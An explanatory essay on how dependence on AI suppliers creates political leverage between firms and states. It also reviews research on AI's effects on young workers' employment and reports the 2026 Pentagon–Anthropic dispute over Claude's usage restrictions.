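# Economic dependence on AI and the power of states, compared with AI's effects on jobs and society

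## How economic dependence turns into political leverage

Economic dependence on artificial intelligence is the reliance of firms, public offices, armies and treasuries on AI systems that others build and run. About a dozen providers account for most use of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time, and some of the underlying hardware comes from a single supplier. Governments buy from these companies, tax them, license their exports and compete to host their data centres. Each of these ties gives one side something it can withhold from the other. Whether withholding it would change anyone's behaviour is a political question, separate from the more familiar question of how AI affects jobs. Social scientists developed most of the ideas for answering this political question decades ago by studying small groups, oil concessions and the trade policy of the 1930s.

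### Dependence and its price

The clearest definition of dependence comes from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that A depends more on B the more A values what B can provide, and less the more easily A can get it elsewhere. The difficulty of switching also matters. An employee with another job offer depends less on the present employer only if changing jobs is easy. Similarly, a ministry that buys AI depends on its supplier to the extent that it values the service and cannot replace it quickly or cheaply. The money, time and performance it would lose by changing suppliers are its switching cost.

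Emerson then set A's power over B equal to B's dependence on A, or $P_{ab} = D_{ba}$, and B's power over A equal to A's dependence on B, or $P_{ba} = D_{ab}$. On this definition, power is a property of a relation, so calling a company "powerful" means little without saying over whom. Power is also only a potential, which becomes visible when one party demands something the other would rather refuse, so years of smooth contracts are no evidence that neither side has any. Mutual dependence does not cancel out, and two parties who need each other badly can each have a lot of power over the other. Leverage is this potential in use, the ability to get another party to change its conduct because refusing would be worse for it than complying.

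Emerson argues that unequal relations tend to be unstable, because the stronger side is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker side then looks for relief. The weaker side can learn to want the good less, find another source, give the stronger side more reason to value the relation (Emerson mentions status), or join with others so that the stronger side has nobody else to turn to. A government that depends on an AI supplier might therefore run fewer tasks on the system, pay to keep a second supplier in business, offer the first one official prestige, or buy jointly with its allies.

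Emerson also described a response that leaves the imbalance unchanged, in which the weaker party revises its own values until the demand no longer hurts. A government that came to regard its supplier's preferences as its own policy would fit this description, and an outsider would have trouble telling this from honest agreement.

He based this mainly on small-group research, though he meant it to apply to nations too, and he declined to give a single measure of dependence. A calculation therefore helps, even with invented numbers.

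Suppose a government gains 100 from an AI system that costs the company 20 to supply. The next best system is worth 70 to the government after paying for it, but switching costs 20. If the two sides reach no agreement, the government is therefore left with 70 − 20 = 50, its outside option, and the company earns nothing. A deal creates 100 − 20 = 80 of value, so the surplus to divide is 80 − 50 = 30. If they split it equally, the government pays 35, which covers the company's costs plus 15, and is left with 65.

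Now let the switching cost rise to 60, because the government has meanwhile retrained its staff and rewritten its software around the system. The system itself is no better than before. The outside option drops to 10, the surplus grows to 70 and the price goes to 20 + 35 = 55. With $V$ for the value of the system, $c$ for the company's cost and $o$ for the government's outside option, the price is

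$$p = c + \frac{V - c - o}{2},$$

so each extra unit of switching cost raises the price by half a unit. The equal split is only an assumption, and a party that could afford to wait would probably do better than half. The ceiling does not depend on it, though. The government would pay anything up to $V - o$ before walking away became the better choice, and that ceiling moves from 50 to 90. It is about as close as one can get to a number for Emerson's dependence.

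The company has an outside option too, and governments gain leverage over their suppliers when that option is worse. If the company lost this contract, it might also lose business worth 10 from customers who follow the government's lead, so its outside option would be −10. With the switching cost back at 20, the surplus becomes 40. The company gains half of that, which leaves it −10 + 20 = 10 above its costs, and the price falls from 35 to 30.

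The price can take the form of policy as well as money. A company in a position to charge 55 might accept 35 in cash and the rest as a tax exemption, a building permit or a rule that nobody writes. Officials may even prefer to pay like this, since a contract shows up in the budget, while the cost of a missing rule falls on other people and usually later. Here economic dependence becomes political. (It also becomes hard to measure: the two sides may put quite different values on the same permit.)

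### Who has already sunk the money

Outside options change over time. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist who wrote about multinational companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), called the best-known pattern the obsolescing bargain. A host state is one where a company sells or operates without being legally based there. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among countries, so a state that hopes to host it has to offer good terms. Once the company has spent its money on a shaft it can't take away, it no longer has that choice, and the host can raise the royalty.

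Data centres fit this pattern well, but an AI model fits it badly when the company runs the model in its home state, where it has its main legal obligations, and sells access abroad over the internet. The host government then has few assets on its soil that it could put pressure on. In the invented example above, the roles are reversed, because the customer made the investment it could not recover and its position got worse.

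Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, list the tools that companies and states can use to pressure each other. Companies can threaten to relocate, or create jobs and industries that a country then hesitates to put at risk. Singh and Reuel give Singapore, where the technology industry made up 17.7% of GDP in 2024, as an example of a state whose performance depends on decisions inside global firms. States can restrict access to chips, insist on government-run data centres or cut a company off from the power grid. The grid matters more as the industry grows. Singh and Reuel cite an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres worldwide will more than double their electricity demand by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours.

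Their main argument is that states and AI companies also strengthen each other, with states providing subsidies and companies providing surveillance or military tools, so one can gain without the other losing. That seems right, but a list of tools leaves out what a state loses by using them, and that loss decides the outcome in most cases. For example, a government that cuts the power to a data centre may lose services that its own offices use.

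### Influence without a demand

Businesses can also influence officials without asking for anything, when officials fear losing the investment, jobs or services those businesses provide. Political scientists call this structural power. Instrumental power is influence that businesses seek deliberately, by lobbying, spending on elections or hiring former officials.

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, argued in "The Market as Prison" (1982) that when a government adopts a policy business dislikes, firms invest less because investing has become less profitable. People then lose work, and officials lose popularity. Nobody has to plan this punishment, and the expectation of it keeps many reforms off the agenda. Lindblom had already argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business is more than one interest group among many. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books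 stressed his rule that no form of political authority does without market activity. The more recent *Politics is no Match for Business* applies his idea of business's "privileged position" to the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where his car company Tesla opened a factory.

The sociologist Fred Block described the mechanism in a 1977 essay, now available from Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Officials of any ideology depend on a reasonable level of economic activity, because in a slump tax revenue falls, borrowing gets harder, and voters turn against whoever is in office. Private investors largely determine that level, so collectively they hold a veto over government policy, even though each of them looks only at profit.

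Block traced how this could bring down a reforming government. Speculators sell the currency on the day after the election. If the government continues with its reforms, prices rise and capital leaves. It responds with controls on prices and foreign exchange, which frighten investors further, and rising unemployment finally brings it down. He had Chile under Salvador Allende in mind, among other cases. Block thought that conspiracies against such a government may well exist but aren't needed to bring it down, and that lobbying and campaign money only add to the influence business already has.

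Block argued that the welfare state grew despite this strong veto because workers pressed governments to take on new tasks, officials liked the larger powers that came with them, and the veto sometimes fails. It fails in a major war, when the state controls capital flows, military orders keep factories busy, and a firm that disrupted the economy would look unpatriotic. It also fails in a deep depression, when a threat to stop investing has little force because hardly anyone is investing, but it returns when the economy recovers.

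This argument has two limits when applied to AI. Investors hold Block's veto collectively, so a single AI company shares in it only if its own spending is large enough to affect a whole economy, or if other firms would also leave if it did. Structural and instrumental power are also hard to tell apart in practice. YES! Magazine's *The Secret to Corporate Power* distinguishes ordinary disinvestment, as when carmakers cut production because demand is low, from a "capital strike", in which firms withhold investment and promise to bring it back in exchange for a change of policy. An outside observer cannot tell from a closed plant alone which of the two has happened.

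Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist who reworked these ideas after the financial crisis of 2008, added that structural power varies from issue to issue and depends on what officials believe. A company's threat to leave works if ministers believe that it would go and that its departure would do harm, even if they are wrong. Companies can try to influence these beliefs. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a report from a left-leaning think tank that wants governments to decouple from these firms, describes large technology companies telling Western governments for years that China might overtake the United States and that the companies were the best defence against it. Common Wealth treats this mostly as a self-serving story, though it may be partly true. An official who accepts it will see more to lose in regulating the companies, which increases their structural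 power even if they invest nothing more.

### Dependence between states

States also do this to one another. Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, explained how in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade obviously strengthens a country by bringing in goods it needs and can stockpile, which he called the supply effect. His more original point was that trade also gives large countries influence over small ones, because the same flow of goods can be most of a small country's trade and a tiny share of a large one's. If it stops, the small country loses its main market and has to rebuild whole industries, while the large one is barely affected. A large state can therefore steer its trade towards smaller partners, let their economies grow around its market, and later ask for political favours. It may not have to ask, since exporters in the small country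 will press their own government to stay on good terms.

In Emerson's notation, this is a large gap between $D_{ab}$ and $D_{ba}$. Hirschman added that a state can create the gap on purpose, through trade that looks generous at the time.

In a commentary on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen finds the same logic in Donald Trump's trade policy, where leverage comes from access to the large US market and to American high technology. Other countries have responded much as Hirschman's supply effect suggests, by stockpiling rare earths and trying to make more of their own semiconductors. The big change since 1945 is in finance. International capital markets barely functioned when Hirschman wrote, but the United States could exploit Russia's financial dependence after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

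In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Global networks for payments, data and components tend to grow around a few central points. A state with legal authority over one of these points can close it to an adversary, which is the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which is the panopticon effect. Akimitsu (2026) briefly summarises both effects in *Artificial Intelligence*. A chokepoint is a point in a supply network that one state or company controls and can close to others. A state can have this leverage even if it trades little with its target, provided the target cannot bypass the point the state controls.

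In a working paper, Akimitsu tries to locate these points in the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all suppliers. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Layer of the AI supply chain | Index |
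|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Gallium production, by country | about 9,800 |
| Leading-edge lithography (machines that print chips) | 10,000 |

Concentration is low in the parts of the supply chain that get the most public debate, but extreme further up. Akimitsu points out that an input like gallium is such a small part of the cost of a finished chip that even a steep rise in its price would hardly matter, whereas losing it altogether stops production. The owner of a chokepoint therefore has much more to gain from being able to refuse to supply it than from charging more.

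Governments have reason to fear the makers of AI models, even though the top of the table shows low concentration. An index of 1,150 corresponds to about nine equal suppliers, which gives a new customer a choice but doesn't help an existing one whose switching cost has reached 60. The index for models also measures concentration among companies, regardless of their nationality. If most of the nine answer to the same government, that government can close the market to a foreign buyer almost as effectively as a monopolist could.

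### Three relations of dependence

Arguments about AI and power often conflate three relationships that need different remedies. One is a state's dependence on a company, as when an army uses a commercial model for planning. The state can reduce this dependence by using a second supplier, or by using its authority over the company if the company is based there. The first option requires a second supplier worth having, which is why some writers worry about one company gaining a decisive lead.

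A state can also depend on another state through a company. The supplier may want to sell, but its government may forbid the sale. Bargaining with the company won't help then, and neither will turning to a second supplier from the same country. Hirschman, along with Farrell and Newman, is more useful for understanding this dependence between states, while Vernon and Lindblom are more useful on dealings with the company itself.

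The oldest of the three is a state's dependence on its own people for taxes, work and soldiers. By Emerson's equation, the people's power over the state equals this dependence. Block's officials worry about revenue and public support because of the same dependence that gives investors their veto, but people can also withhold their own work, taxes and military service. AI that did people's work could weaken their power over the state. The rentier state is a rough precedent, since it gets most of its revenue from a resource and not from taxing its people's work.

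Labour and social effects differ from all three. They are what AI does to people's hiring, pay, tasks and careers, and to their lives outside work, such as their schooling and relationships. Researchers can look for them in payrolls and surveys. These effects may be serious without shifting any political leverage. If young people struggle to find a first job while the state still needs everyone else's taxes, they are worse off, but the government depends on its citizens about as much as before. Leverage starts to shift only when the state could manage without the work of a large part of the population.

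## Young workers in AI-exposed jobs and the measured effects on society

The most closely watched evidence on AI and jobs comes from American payroll records held by ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million workers. Three Stanford economists used anonymised ADP data to report in August 2025 that the youngest workers in certain AI-exposed occupations were falling behind. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the work to June 2026 and finds that the gap has widened. The labour market otherwise shows little sign of damage from AI.

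### How the payroll study works

The economists kept only firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021, so that a firm joining ADP wouldn't be counted as new hiring. That leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The sample leans towards larger firms. About 30% of job titles are missing, and the economists filled in what they could from each worker's other records.

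They then ranked occupations by exposure to AI. Their main ranking is based on a 2024 article in *Science* by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who split occupations into tasks and rated each task. Roughly, a task counts in full if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software. The economists used these scores to sort occupations into five groups, or quintiles. Software developers and technical writers rank near the top, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. Exposure here measures what a model might be able to do, so an occupation can rank high even if few people in it use AI.

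The comparison is between two groups of 22 to 25-year-olds. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed group kept pace, it would stand at 1.10 times its starting level. It actually stands at 0.89, and the shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19,$$

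or 19%. About half of this gap is growth that never came, so it would be wrong to say that a fifth of these jobs have disappeared. The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%. (Earlier versions of the study led with figures of 13% and 16%, but those came from a regression that adjusts for shocks to individual firms, and they don't belong in the same series.)

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues see no widespread displacement. The losses among young workers are consistent with this because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample. Total employment in that age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss in more exposed ones.

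The gap opened because firms hired fewer beginners. Rates of leaving or losing a job fell for young workers in both exposed and less exposed occupations, so layoffs can't explain the gap. Most of the people who lost out therefore never worked for these firms, and they may not know which one would have hired them.

For evidence on the mechanism, the economists used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They separated queries that hand a task to the AI from queries that ask for help with it. For each standard deviation increase in the first kind of use, an occupation's employment growth among young workers was about 10 percentage points lower. This association shrinks steadily with age, possibly because language models are good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what beginners bring to a job, but worse at what people learn through practice. In occupations where people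 mostly use AI for help, employment is flat or rising.

### Education, the pandemic and the national surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and publish considerable evidence that weakens a causal interpretation. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles for 22- to 25-year-olds, adjusted for other features of their occupations. The sample of firms goes back to 2018.

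| Adjustment | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3, so the data no longer exclude a gap of zero. How much this weakens the AI explanation depends on why education matters. If AI harms young workers by replacing textbook knowledge, adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured. But schooling lost during the pandemic could also have hurt young graduates, independently of AI. These explanations are hard to separate in the data because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% college graduates.

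Part of the decline in exposed occupations reversed a pandemic-era boom. These occupations gained about 13 points on the others up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points undid the earlier gain. The other 17 took young workers in exposed jobs below their 2018–2019 position, which a simple return to normal would not have done. Most of that further drop came after ChatGPT's release.

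The gap may not be as large outside ADP's clients. In the US Census Bureau's large American Community Survey, the gap between the top and bottom quintiles from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. They conflict for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in the most exposed jobs gaining ground. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents explains part of the discrepancy.

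Government payroll data support the direction of the effect. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, grouped American employment by industry and state. The study found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of these groups fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because hiring dropped. The pattern is therefore probably real, but 19% is a poor estimate for the whole country.

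### The remote-work explanation

After the pandemic, much office work moved into people's homes, and the occupations that could move are largely the ones in which language models are useful. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, find a rank correlation of 0.77 between an occupation's exposure to AI and its exposure to remote work. Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners, because managers find it harder to supervise people they don't see and beginners learn less from colleagues who work elsewhere. In one field study Lambert and Schindler cite, engineers who sat near their co-workers received 18.3% more feedback.

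The data cover 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The study compares how the junior share of new hires changed in more and less exposed occupations. Taken alone, an increase of two standard deviations in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a junior share about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. When both are included in the same regression, the effect of remote work stays about the same, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

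A small calculation shows why the first two results decide nothing. Suppose that remote work changes the junior share by $\gamma$ for each standard deviation of exposure and that AI has no effect whatever. Because the two exposures have a correlation of $\rho$, a regression that includes only AI will still give it an effect of about

$$\rho\gamma = 0.77\,\gamma,$$

treating the rank correlation as an ordinary one. AI would get the blame for more than three quarters of what remote work did. The reverse is equally true if AI is the real cause. Putting both into one regression solves this in principle, but the overlap between them inflates the standard errors by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, or about 1.6, and the variable with the better measurement tends to take credit from the other. Lambert and Schindler simulated that last problem and concluded that only implausibly large errors in the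 AI measure could have produced their result.

Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than other firms with a similar mix of occupations. This is better evidence than exposure scores because it is based on what firms actually did, although firms that choose remote work may differ in other ways too.

Timing also favours remote work over AI as an explanation for the relative decline in junior hiring. Deming, an economist at Harvard, points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York finding that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely.

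In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with ADP's payroll records. Exposure to AI still predicted a falling junior share of new hires after they accounted for remote work. They suspect that the data sources explain the disagreement. Payroll records show who has a job more reliably than online résumés do, but ADP's cover one country and one company's clients. The two teams also define junior workers differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the position.

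The explanations are compatible. Deming thinks remote work turned routine office tasks into something a machine could take over, in which case the first shock contributed to the second.

### Studies that find little or nothing

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American college graduates. This is compatible with the payroll study, which measured a different outcome. Employment in an occupation can fall without much change in unemployment, because a graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a café counts as employed, and one who returns to university isn't in the labour force. The result still limits how much harm one can infer from an employment gap in certain occupations, since some of the missing beginners evidently found other work.

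The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in AI-exposed occupations. A weak job market for all beginners would produce this pattern even without AI, but the pattern doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI on graduates.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations whether they used AI chatbots, and linked the answers to administrative records of pay and hours. They compared changes over time between users and non-users, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't. According to Lambert and Schindler's summary, there was little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.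 The first version of the paper ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

This is probably the best evidence that adopting chatbots had little effect on people who already had jobs. It is weaker evidence about beginners whom firms never hired, and the period studied ends before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own. Denmark's labour market also differs a good deal from America's.

Findings elsewhere are mixed. Rost and Stephany cite German research in which the association between AI exposure and young people's employment is negative but not statistically significant after adjusting for remote work and the recession. They also cite a study of 110 economies, which found that job postings fell in relative terms in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank holds that nobody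 can yet attribute young workers' weak position specifically to AI or remote work.

### What would separate the explanations

Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks have fairly high exposure to AI but have to work on site, while therapists and lawyers can work from home but have comparatively low exposure. Occupations like these help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that among on-site occupations, young workers' employment grew more slowly in those with higher exposure to AI, such as bank teller. Few on-site occupations have high exposure, so this is evidence against remote work as the only cause of the slower growth, but it doesn't show how much is due to AI.

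A better test would need records of which firms adopted AI, and when, joined to payrolls that show age and occupation. ADP's data can't support this because the firms are anonymous. The economists could only compare states, and found the steepest decline for exposed young workers, about 19% in the top quintile, in the states that use Claude most. Firms also choose when to adopt AI, and some may do so because they had already decided to hire less. The clearest evidence would come from a company that gave AI tools to some offices before others for reasons unrelated to hiring. Firms that bring everyone back to the office would offer a similar test of the rival theory that remote work reduced junior hiring. If junior hiring stays low at those firms, that theory becomes less convincing.

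Experiments on managers can isolate the mechanism, but they measure intentions rather than actual hiring. In mid-2026 Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more staff. Some managers, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised, while others read that it required judgement and knowledge of context. Those given the more complex work were on average 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced people over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. The expected reduction for experienced people surprised Rost and Stephany, who had predicted that firms would hire more of them to supervise the AI. The answers fit the idea that AI competes with the simple tasks juniors usually get.

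### Pay, inequality and electricity

The evidence on pay is as divided as the evidence on jobs. Lambert and Schindler report that José Azar and colleagues, using résumés and job advertisements in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), found that average wages in exposed firms fell by 4.5%, while starting wages fell by 6.3% for junior positions and 5.9% for mid-level ones. In ADP's payrolls, by contrast, base pay has followed much the same trend at every age and level of exposure, and changes in young people's starting pay show no obvious link to exposure. Both sources have limits. Base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs, and Azar's design relies on exposure, so it may pick up effects of remote work. A wage cut of 4–6% is possible, but the payroll data do not confirm it.

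AI's measured effect on inequality depends largely on whether one compares people within a job or across jobs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) summarises a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. They solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced agents improved most. This narrows the gap between novices and experts who have jobs. But the employer can also handle the same number of calls with fewer novices, and the comparison excludes those it doesn't hire.

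Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out in theory what could happen across jobs. Their model has workers whom AI can replace, workers who build AI and are also useful elsewhere, and workers such as nurses who do neither. As long as AI and replaceable workers do the same tasks side by side, the wage $w_S$ of a replaceable worker must equal the price of the AI that does the same work. Under competition that price equals the cost of producing AI, which depends in turn on wages. It follows from their equations that

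$$\frac{w_C}{w_S} = (\Phi A)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $w_C$ is the wage of the builders, $A$ the productivity of AI production, $\alpha$ the builders' share of its labour costs and $\Phi$ a constant. If $\alpha$ is one half, doubling productivity quadruples the wage ratio. The number of workers of each kind doesn't appear in the formula, so retraining some replaceable workers as builders would help those who switch without changing the ratio for the rest. Replaceable workers' wages fall even as total output rises, and the nurses' wages grow in line with output.

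A government could tax the winners to compensate the losers, leaving everyone better off than before. If one company monopolised AI, however, its profits would at first be too small to cover that compensation, and the government would have to tax the builders as well. These conclusions follow from assumptions, and nobody has yet measured a wage ratio changing in this way.

Electricity use is a social effect that can be measured more directly. Marciniak reports, from figures that Ireland's energy regulator published in 2025, that data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. The figure covers all data centres, including those that store photographs or stream films, so AI accounts for only part of it. The regulator now requires new data centres to provide their own generation or storage capacity. In parts of West London, where data centres contributed to a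 shortage of grid capacity, some housing developers were told from 2022 onwards that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. Such delays keep families from moving into new homes, an effect that payroll data don't capture.

### From lost jobs to votes

Lost jobs can change elections, and industrial robots provide the best-studied precedent. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared American local labour markets by how many robots their industries had adopted. Support for Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election was higher where exposure to robots was greater, even after they accounted for trade, offshoring and other explanations. They calculated that if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency. The vote in those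 states was so close that almost any factor with a modest effect could have changed the result, so the regional pattern is more reliable than the calculation of who would have won.

In a 2021 article, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig estimated individuals' exposure to robots in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, because comparing regions doesn't show whether the people threatened by robots were the ones who changed their vote. A person's current job is a misleading measure of exposure, since someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a van. They therefore estimated which occupations a person with a given background would probably have had before automation, and combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even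 after adjusting for attitudes to immigration, status and globalisation.

This evidence is historical, and AI may not have the same effects. Robots replaced mainly factory workers, often in mid-career and in regions with few other good jobs. In the ADP data, women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age. Employment of the most exposed young workers has fallen most in the West (about 21%) and the Northeast (13%), and least in the Midwest and South (7–9%). The regions losing most therefore differ considerably from those that mattered in 2016. Young people who don't get a first office job may also react differently from people in a town that loses its factory, and young people vote less.

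Fear of losing work to AI is already common. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the AI experts surveyed. It is less certain whether such fears change political demands. In a survey experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that AI would transform work and randomly varied how soon. Earlier dates made people somewhat more worried about jobs but barely changed their support for retraining or a basic income. The experiment may understate the effect of real job losses, because reading a forecast is a milder experience than a year of rejected applications. It also measured support for policies rather than voting, which can change even when people's views on retraining do not.

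Studies of this kind measure what voters want rather than what a government can do. In Frey and his colleagues' counterfactual, a different president takes office in 2017, but the calculation doesn't show whether either candidate could have made a robot manufacturer act against its wishes. A government might win an election by promising to restrain AI companies, then find that its tax office runs on their software and would take two years to switch. Conversely, a government with several good suppliers could have all the leverage it needs while its voters show no interest in using it. Voters can strengthen a government's bargaining position by making officials more willing to accept the expense and disruption of switching, but they don't make switching any easier. Job losses on a much larger scale could also weaken citizens' bargaining power over the state, and vote counts would not show this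 as long as elections went on as before.

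## The Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, decided to stop using Claude, an AI model that its analysts were relying on in a war, after its supplier, Anthropic, refused to let the military use it for two purposes. The department took about seven months to remove Claude, and also tried to stop every company that works for the military from doing business with Anthropic. Both sides had to describe their fears and losses in court, so outsiders can judge fairly well who depended on whom.

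### From a contract clause to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers, permitting, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system kills people without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin set out these facts, which neither side disputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

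In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department now wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have gone against his order.

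On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep using and the second implies that it is essential.

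Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the military and some others. Hegseth then ordered the military's contractors, suppliers and partners not to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The United States and Israel attacked Iran a day later.

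The department completed the paperwork afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close". On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems.

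### What each side feared

Amodei's emails to Michael were mostly about reliability. He argued that Claude was not yet dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic might therefore not support a use even if it was lawful. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

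The department cared more about who decides. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions. Michael also cited an executive who had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation, although Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

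The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a more moderate version of the department's case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical military software keeping control over lawful uses of it. Someone who agrees with both of Anthropic's exclusions could still reasonably share this worry, because a commander could need the supplier's consent in the middle of an operation.

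It is less clear that Anthropic had such control. Michael's assessment warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that after delivering a model it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what military users ask it. The exclusions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government's lawyers later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during operations and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version before delivery.

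Anthropic was therefore somewhat like Vernon's mining company, which can't take its shaft away. Anthropic could withhold only its next model. That would still give it some leverage, because rivals overtake an ageing model within months, but the customer would have time to look for a replacement.

### Two statutes and two answers

Hegseth based his determination on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives federal agencies a similar power. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days to contest a FASCSA exclusion by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both there and in Lin's court in California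 on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California (Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Katsas and Rao; Henderson dissenting) |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | a person |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Interim ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Request to suspend the exclusion refused, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |
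| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No causal link to the company's speech |
| Due process | Violated | Satisfied |

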